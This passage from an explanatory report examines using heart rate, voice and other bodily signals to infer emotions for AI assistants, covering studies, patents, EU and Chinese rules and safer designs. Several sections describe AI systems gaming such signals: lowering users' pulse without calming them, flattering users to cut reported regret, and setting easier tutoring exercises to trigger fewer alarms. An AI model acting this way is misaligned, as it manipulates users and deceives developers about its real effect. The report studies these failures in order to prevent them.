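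Shimgekar and colleagues also found that heart rate was about 4 beats per minute lower during conversations than in the hour before or after. They do not attribute the lower rate to the chatbot, because they had not adjusted for activity and people usually sit down to chat.

The publicity for UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa prototype, is more ambitious. The university's announcement, *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, describes a digital therapy assistant that continuously monitors a user's emotional state through signals such as heart rate variability and speech. Karim Al Ghoul, who led the work, says in the announcement that the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference".

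Al Ghoul's (2026) thesis, *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, describes a test that used no real-time emotional data. Twenty-four people each played one of three fictional characters, either a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or someone with borderline personality disorder. Since there were no real measurements for these characters, Al Ghoul wrote plausible emotional records for them covering the previous 30 days. The participants typed messages to four versions of the system and rated each version from 1 to 5.

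| Version | Like therapy | Empathy | Personalisation | Would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| With instructions to act as a therapist | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 2.83 |
| Also with passages from a therapy textbook | 3.92 | 4.04 | 4.00 | 3.46 |
| Also with the character's history and invented emotional records | 4.50 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.30 |

The largest improvement came from the instructions, which any developer could write without a sensor. The last step added the character's personal and medical history along with the emotional records, so the history alone might explain the improvement from that step. The order of the versions may also have influenced the ratings. Participants always tried GPT-4o alone third, straight after a better version. None tried the full system first, and 16 of the 24 tried it last. The full system also asked for a username,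 so participants could tell it was the personalised one.

The test shows that people liked a chatbot that appeared to know its user's circumstances. It gives no evidence on whether a watch can detect the user's emotions. The team still plans to add help triggered by live watch data.

### Patents and products

In July 2026, the US patent office published an application from Meta for a device that would listen to its user all day and log their emotions. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* drew wide attention to it, although Meta had only applied for the patent, and an application doesn't have to include a test of how well the idea works. According to The Hacker News' *Meta Files Patent for AI That Can Listen All Day* (2026), the device could be glasses, a watch, headphones or a home speaker. Software would transcribe the user's speech, estimate emotion from their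 words, tone, sighs and laughs, and record the time, place and activity. Some versions would also use pupil size, blinking and the posts the user looks at.

In one example from the application, the device tells its user, "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." The user could check the claim about sighing by counting sighs. The claim about happiness is an inference, and people laugh more in company whether or not they are happier. The device would also cite the words it based each reading on, such as insults for a reading of anger. Users could then spot some mistakes, but a quotation can't show whether someone was joking.

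According to The Next Web (2026), the device could also link mood to the times when someone takes medication. If a woman takes a tablet every evening at dinner with her family and sounds happier then, the log could make the tablet look effective when being with her family is what lifted her mood.

Meta has not announced such a product, and a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company often files patents to disclose concepts. Amazon has sold something similar. Its Halo wristband, launched in 2020, gave wearers feedback on how they came across, based on the pitch and pace of their voice. The Next Web reports that Amazon removed the microphones from the 2021 model after public criticism. Amazon ended the product line in 2023, though The Hacker News notes that it never gave privacy as the reason.

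Nirva, a small company, has announced a titanium pendant. According to Notebookcheck's *Nirva Necklace and Nirva Bracelet with emotion trackers for mindful living*, the pendant has two microphones and a UV light sensor, and records conversations throughout the day. The app turns these conversations into a journal and offers advice on moods and relationships. In January, Smith (2026) reported in *Nirva AI Jewelry Wants to Be Your Emotional Guide* that the company planned to deliver the pendant in the first half of the year. In July, the trade newsletter Fitt Insider (2026) reported that Nirva had raised $8 million to launch it.

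The Halo came before Nirva's pendant, which Nirva calls the world's first emotion tracker, according to Tom's Guide's *The Oura for your emotions is here*. Best Buy already sells another emotion-tracking pendant for about $200, and its listing, *Nuna*, gives the metrics measured as "Not Applicable".

Smith describes Nirva's privacy promises, including a switch that pauses recording, but reports no test of whether the pendant reads moods correctly. The company says its advice becomes more precise with use. The software could plausibly learn facts this way, such as the names of a user's friends, but to learn about her feelings it would need her own reports, as any personal model does. Some users may enter these in the journal. Nirva could test the pendant cheaply by comparing its readings with what a few hundred wearers say they are feeling at the time.

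Other companies have filed patents for technology that could be used at work. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists filings by Microsoft for recording expressions and body language in meetings, by Amazon for tracking emotions through the voice, and by Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. The article objects that good office work usually takes concentration, which rarely makes people smile. A system that rewarded cheerful faces in meetings would therefore penalise people who were concentrating.

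### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers explain that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary.

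The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which means data about their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Hacker News considers it arguable whether a device that mainly listens would count. It probably would, because the preamble includes a raised voice and whispering among the cues that count when software uses them to infer emotion. Software that only analyses the words in a transcript would probably fall outside the definition.

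The workplace ban protects employees but not customers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not use voice software to track whether its staff sound angry, but the ban doesn't stop it from using the same software on callers. The Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly, saying that general stress monitoring at work does not qualify as a safety measure and that systems for detecting burnout or depression there remain prohibited. A European hospital that used watches to look for burnout in its doctors, as Ayres and colleagues did in Kansas City, could therefore break the law even if it wanted to help them.

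A score's name may also affect how the Act treats it. The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, which allows systems that detect when a pilot or driver is falling asleep. An employer might argue that Garmin's "body battery" measures fatigue, unlike its stress score, although both depend on the same watch's sensors.

The definition may also miss systems that use bodily signals without inferring an emotion. The Adelaide chatbot had instructions to infer each person's state, so a commercial version would probably meet the definition. A chatbot trained only to persuade, with heart rate as one of its inputs, might never infer an emotion. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A one-point change of opinion about social media probably wouldn't count as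 significant harm.

Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition under certain conditions. Organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it, a requirement The Hacker News expected to start in August 2026. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal purposes. The owner of a listening pendant would therefore not have to warn her dinner guests under this rule, though other privacy laws might require it.

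The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it is legal. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks, arrange for human oversight and state how accurate their systems are. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to stand-alone uses such as emotion recognition.

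Once the duties apply, a company such as Nirva would have to publish accuracy figures to sell an emotion tracker in the EU. But a buyer would still need to know whether those figures measured agreement with listeners' judgements or with the wearers' own reports.

### China's rules and UNESCO's recommendation

China has taken the opposite approach, out of concern that people may become too attached to AI companions. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service while protecting their privacy, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. It would also bar providers from designing services to replace social contact or control users' psychology.

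The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Regulators often revise drafts after consultation, so the draft shows what the regulator wanted but may not match what providers must now do.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It mainly concerns devices that record or alter brain activity, but it also covers other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using such technology to monitor workers' productivity. UNESCO can't enforce it, so its effect depends on whether governments write it into their laws.

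A duty to look after users can encourage the same sensing that other rules restrict. Suppose a company sells a voice companion in Shanghai and Paris. In Shanghai, under a rule like the one in China's draft, it would have to watch for signs of despair or dependence, and analysing users' tone of voice would be an obvious way to do so. In Paris, it would have to tell users about the analysis. If a French employer gave the companion to its staff, the analysis could be illegal.

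The company could avoid much of this conflict by leaving tone of voice out. Hours of use late at night are better evidence of dependence than a tense voice, and a transcript is often better than sound for judging how pleasant a speaker's feelings seem. Using these instead would probably keep the feature outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition. However, the company would still be searching private conversations for signs of distress, which a user might mind more than having her pulse measured.

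## Safer ways to use the signals

A signal too weak to serve as a reward can still help a system decide when to ask a question. Developers can also limit how much a signal influences training, and check the results with measures that the system could not exploit.

### Asking the user

Emotion researchers already use heart signals to time their questions. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, people wore heart and motion sensors for eight hours a day. Their phones prompted them to report how they felt whenever their heart rhythm changed sharply while they were still. On the first day, the trigger was a change of more than 167 milliseconds in the interval between beats over eight seconds. At a resting rate of 60 beats per minute, that is a rise of about 12 beats per minute or a fall of about 9. The researchers then adjusted the trigger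 so that each person received about 20 prompts a day.

With this design, a false alarm only leads to one unnecessary question, and the user can correct a misreading before the system acts on it. The system also has no incentive to manipulate her pulse if developers keep both the readings and the number of alarms out of training. Rewarding the system for causing fewer alarms would again reward it for keeping the user calm.

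An alarm triggered by heart, pupil or voice signals misses distress that doesn't change those signals. Asking users how they feel only after an alarm also gives a distorted picture of their day, because most of the answers come from moments of high arousal. Asking at a few random times as well would correct this and show how much distress the alarm misses.

People can tire of answering survey questions. *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions based on real-time detection of daily-life stress* (Bögemann, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that enrolled 215 students at five sites in Europe and Israel. A study phone sent each student ten short surveys a day, and software combined the answers about mood with heart rate and skin conductance from a wristband. When the combined score was high, the phone offered a two- to three-minute exercise, such as looking for a positive side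 to a bad event.

The students completed only 43% of the surveys, compared with about 80% in typical studies. They also completed 43% of the exercises offered. Some found the constant notifications stressful. Bögemann and colleagues were testing whether the system was practical, so these results don't show whether the exercises reduced stress.

Frequent questions can also change the people who answer them. *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment* found that people distinguished their emotions more finely after about 14 days of intensive questioning. This may be good for them, but a company testing an app that questions its users should ask the comparison group the same questions. Otherwise, it may attribute an effect of the questions to the sensor.

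### Comparing people with their own baseline

Bögemann and colleagues first recorded each student during a week without exams or major deadlines. They expressed later readings as distances from the student's average for that week. They also used that week to estimate how much each student's arousal usually rose with movement, and the software subtracted this expected rise. If a student's arousal score was 1.1 while she walked, and walking at that pace usually raised it by 0.8, only 0.3 counted towards stress.

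A personal baseline corrects for lasting differences between people in age, fitness or skin, but it can go out of date. Week-to-week changes within a student accounted for 18% of the variation in the number of skin conductance responses, while lasting differences between students accounted for 8%. For negative mood, the figures were 13% and 42%, so one week of data was a better guide to a student's usual mood than to her usual sweating.

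Updating the baseline can hide a slow decline. Suppose a man's resting heart rate rises by one beat per minute every week, and an app compares it with his average over the previous four weeks. The app will always show a rise of 2.5 beats, even after three months, when the total rise is about 13. Keeping the original baseline alongside the updated one would reveal the full rise.

A personal threshold also can't show how stressed someone is in absolute terms. Bögemann and colleagues set theirs so that 40% of moments in the first week would count as stressful, because they wanted everyone to practise the exercises regularly. In later weeks, 43% of completed surveys triggered an exercise. That figure mostly reflects the chosen threshold, so it would be misleading for an app to tell students they were stressed 43% of the time.

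### Limiting distress

A developer who does use a signal in training can penalise only high readings:

reward = task quality − w × (strain above the limit)

The penalty is zero below the limit, and the weight w determines its size above it. The woman who was afraid of phone calls had a rise in heart rate of 15 beats per minute when she first practised. If the limit is a rise of 25, neither practising nor sending an email is penalised. The assistant can then choose whichever helps her more, so it no longer has a reason to avoid every difficulty.

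When a user's distress exceeds the limit, the assistant again has an incentive to lower the signal, and it could escape the penalty by telling her to breathe slowly. It could also keep her just below the limit all day. The limit has to apply to each user separately, since an average can hide serious distress in a few people. The rest of the reward needs a good measure of task quality, since limiting distress doesn't make an assistant helpful.

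### Keeping a measure out of training

Developers can detect gaming by tracking a measure that they never use for training or for choosing between versions. Suppose that, before training, a pulse score and users' ratings of how calm they felt had a correlation of 0.3. If training raises the pulse score by one standard deviation and the relationship holds, the ratings should rise by about 0.3 standard deviations. If they rise by only 0.05 in a trial with 1,000 users per version, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error is about 0.09. The system is probably changing users' pulse without making them feel calmer.

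The second measure must have different weaknesses from the first. Skin conductance would be a poor check on pupil size, because a frightening message raises both. Reported pleasantness would be a better check.

A held-out measure also loses its independence if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it. With 20 equally good versions and 1,000 users for each, the top scorer would beat the average by about 0.06 standard deviations through luck alone. Testing that version on new users would remove this advantage. If the developers repeat the process many times, they also need a new measure.

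### Stopping early

The over-optimisation formula from Gao and colleagues also shows how little a developer loses by stopping early. If k is the distance that a language model has moved from its original behaviour, divided by the distance at which the true score peaks, the formula simplifies to:

true gain / greatest possible gain = 2k − k²

Stopping halfway to the peak gives 75% of the maximum gain, while going three times as far as the peak causes a net loss three times the size of the maximum gain. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early. Nobody has measured this curve for bodily signals, so the figures only illustrate the principle.

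Developers can look for the peak by saving versions of the system at several points in training and testing them at the same time on different groups of users. This still takes weeks if the outcome is wellbeing, but developers don't have to wait for one result before starting the next test. Early stopping doesn't help when optimising for a signal makes the outcome worse from the start, as might happen with skin conductance if frightening headlines raised it most.

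### Randomised tests with later follow-up

A later survey can show whether a change found in a randomised comparison lasted. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that sought a relationship with users to systems that avoided one. The relationship-seeking systems improved mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the others. But this benefit shrank over a month of sessions, and the researchers found no benefit to long-term wellbeing. A company that measured mood only after each chat would have chosen the relationship-seeking version.

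Other recent experiments looked for effects outside the conversation, which a sensor worn only during chats would miss. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks, and the surveys covered how well other people understood them and how satisfying they found their social life. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people gave up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and the researchers invited them to a further survey two weeks after the experiment ended.

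These tests need many participants because the effects can be very small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing programme for students, found standardised effects of −0.03 on loneliness and 0.04 on belonging as time passed. A company would need about 6,300 people per version to answer the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions.

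Many people don't complete follow-up surveys. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 people completed the second survey about a year later. At that rate, the company would have to start with about 17,000 people per version. If unhappy users of one version were especially likely to leave, that version would also look better than it was. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. A company can reduce the problem by following up after a few weeks and contacting people who have stopped using the product.

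### The Hume Initiative's testing rules

The Hume Initiative recommends using complementary measures, preserving emotional variety and running randomised tests before release. It also recommends measuring emotions in the days or weeks after use where possible, and withdrawing any application whose benefits don't substantially outweigh its harms.

After release, monitoring should increase with risk and the number of users. An application is low-risk only if its subject is low-risk and people use it for less than 30 minutes a day on average. Any application that people use for more than an hour a day is high-risk. The table shows part of the scale, with the minimum numbers of wellbeing measures and users to sample.

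| Daily users | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | None | 1 measure, every user, weekly | 1 measure, every user, weekly |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 measure, 50 users, weekly | 2 measures, 100 users, daily | 3 measures, 500 users, daily |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2 measures, 400 users, daily | 3 measures, 1,000 users, daily | 4 measures, 4,000 users, daily |
| Over 1 million | 2 measures, 2,000 users, daily | 3 measures, 5,000 users, daily | 4 measures, 10,000 users, daily |

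The largest and riskiest applications should also publish anonymised results.

A company that sampled 10,000 new users each day would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.04 standard deviations between two days. With 50 users a week, the change between two weeks would have to be about 0.56 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, so a small application could do considerable harm before its monitoring showed it. Holidays and news events also change people's moods, so monitoring needs a comparison group that keeps the old version.

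More seriously, the monitoring standards don't explicitly require developers to ask users anything. Because the Hume Initiative ranks expressive behaviour in its top tier, a developer could apparently meet even the strictest standard with measures of voice, facial expression, harmful behaviour and heart rate variability. The Initiative advises pairing expression with occasional self-report, but only as good practice. Making self-report optional is hard to reconcile with its *Guiding Principles*, which treat the people affected by a technology as the best judges of whether it serves their wellbeing.

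The rule on emotional variety is sensible because it would discourage an app from making people uniformly cheerful, but it gives no measure of variety. A developer could compare the range of emotions each user reports before and after a new version, though a user's range might narrow because she has stopped having panic attacks.

Enforcement is weak. The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* calls its recommendations "guideposts" and invites supporters to add their names, but it specifies no inspector or penalty. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* require commercial customers to follow the Initiative's rules, so the company could cut off customers who break them, but it would lose their fees.

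The company's contracts are less specific. Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) don't mention the Initiative, though they incorporate any guidelines that the company posts on its service or links to from it. They let the company close an account for any reason. They also forbid customers from publishing performance information about the service, so a customer could perhaps publish its users' wellbeing scores but not evidence that the tool was inaccurate. Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans deception and the encouragement of self-harm, but doesn't require customers to measure wellbeing.

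An independent auditor with access to the trial data would be a better enforcer, and a regulator could require one. The auditor could start from the standard for empathic systems that IEEE, the engineering association, published in June 2024. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems will add some legal force, but they concern accuracy and oversight more than whether users are better off.

### Training for long-term wellbeing

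In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term wellbeing, using surveys instead of sensors. Current training mostly rewards the response that people prefer at the time. This works for code or summaries, but someone who asks about a failing relationship may prefer an answer that she later regrets following.

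The user would choose the mode herself and pick a role for the assistant. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or evidence. She could always overrule it or give the assistant a different role.

Anderson and colleagues would judge this mode by delayed outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would at first use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only after showing that they were valid. To study overall wellbeing, they suggest existing questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They also want companies to repeat the same tests after each major update, in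 case the new version is more flattering.

Training on delayed answers is difficult because one rating covers a whole series of replies. Anderson and colleagues describe three options, from cheapest to most expensive. Developers could score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. They could train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Or they could compare complete series of conversations and favour those that ended in less regret.

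The second option can use a technique called potential-based shaping, which gives the assistant extra reward when the predicted outcome improves:

extra reward = prediction after the reply − prediction before it

Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 0.4, rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.5. The extra rewards are +0.2 and −0.1. The method sets the prediction to 0 when the conversation ends, which adds −0.5 and brings the total to −0.4. That total depends only on the starting prediction, so it would be the same whatever the assistant said. The extra rewards therefore don't change which behaviour earns the most reward overall, but they do speed up learning. The final reward still has to come from the user's actual answer.

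They want developers to treat helpfulness, truthfulness and users' control over their own decisions as separate targets, and to set explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement.

Anderson and colleagues also answer four objections. One is that training on immediate preferences is the best default because it produces assistants that most users like. The researchers reply that they would add a mode and leave the default in place. Another is that product changes, such as a menu of roles, would be enough. The researchers expect such changes to fail if the underlying model still learns to seek approval.

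The third objection is that long-term surveys are noisy and could lead companies to collect intrusive data. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is hard, and call for voluntary surveys that collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking. This is a good reason to look for something better than engagement, but it doesn't show that delayed surveys would work as a reward.

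The last objection is paternalism, since a company that trains for wellbeing has to decide what wellbeing is. The researchers rely on choice and transparency to limit this, but concede that menus and default settings can still steer people. And when users choose for themselves, those who most need an honest answer may be the least likely to select a coach.

An assistant could also game delayed outcomes. It could reduce regret by convincing users that whatever they did was right, or by hiding evidence of their mistakes. It could increase progress by encouraging people to set easier goals. Anderson and colleagues propose the mode but didn't test it, so nobody knows how often this would happen. Outcomes that don't depend on users' own judgement, such as whether they passed an exam, would help to expose this gaming.

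The table compares their approach with bodily sensing.

| | Delayed surveys | Bodily signals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few minutes of each user's time, plus the cost of reminding people | A suitable device and calibration, but little effort for each reading |
| Delay | Days or weeks | Seconds or minutes |
| Main biases | Missing answers, poor memory, a wish to justify past choices | Movement, temperature, sensor errors, confusion of pleasant and unpleasant arousal |
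| Paternalism | The company chooses the questions, but users judge their own lives | Software may override what users say about their feelings |

A company could use sensors to decide when to ask a question during a conversation, since surveys are too slow for that. It could then use surveys to decide whether asking was worthwhile, since sensor readings can't show whether the conversation did the user any good a month later.

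### An example: a tutoring assistant

Tutoring is a useful test because short-term comfort and long-term benefit often conflict. NSSA, a tutoring research programme at Stanford University, reports that intensive tutoring can add three to more than 15 months of learning and improve wellbeing. It calls for careful checks on privacy and safety before students use AI tools directly. A project described in the University of Cambridge's *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) compared students who had AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor, and looked at effort and perseverance as well as learning.

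The following assistant and all its numbers are invented. An adult is studying probability at home and has agreed to share her heart rate from her watch. A school in the EU could not copy this design unchanged, because the EU bans schools from inferring students' emotions.

1. For two weeks, the assistant records her heart rate while she sits and studies. It averages 72 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 4.
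2. During a hard problem, her heart rate stays at 82 for a minute. That is 2.5 standard deviations above her average, and she hasn't moved for five minutes, so the assistant treats it as a possible sign of strain.
3. The assistant asks, "How is this problem going?" It doesn't tell her that she seems stressed, since messages about their mental state made some learners anxious in the GuideAI study. She can answer "fine", "hard, but let me keep trying" or "stuck", or turn the questions off.
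4. She chooses to keep trying, so the assistant changes nothing. If she had been stuck, it would have offered a hint. It never asks more than twice in a session, and the company doesn't use her heart rate for training.

The company also asks some questions at random times. Students say they are stuck after 24% of alarms and 15% of random questions. A high heart rate is therefore some evidence of difficulty, but most alarms are unnecessary.

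Next, the company randomly assigns 4,800 new students to four versions of the assistant. The first never asks how the student is doing. The second asks after heart rate alarms. The third asks just as often, but at random times. The fourth never asks, but is trained to choose exercises that cause fewer alarms. The company runs this last version only as a supervised experiment.

A month after the course ends, 900 students from each group take a test without the assistant and rate their wellbeing over the past day from 0 to 10. The company has not used the test scores or the wellbeing ratings in training. It has decided in advance to reject any version that noticeably increases the share of students who report severe distress, whatever the average wellbeing rating.

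| Version | Heart rate alarms per hour | Test score after a month | Wellbeing after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1.9 | 61% | 6.4 |
| Questions at random times | 1.9 | 64% | 6.5 |
| Questions after alarms | 1.8 | 65% | 6.5 |
| Trained to reduce alarms | 0.8 | 57% | 6.4 |

If individual test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 1.8 points. Asking questions therefore improved learning, but the extra point from timing them by heart rate could be chance. The differences in wellbeing are also too small to interpret. The version trained to reduce alarms looks best on heart rate but did worst on the test, because it learned to set easier exercises. Given these results, the company should keep the questions, ask them at random times and stop collecting heart rates.
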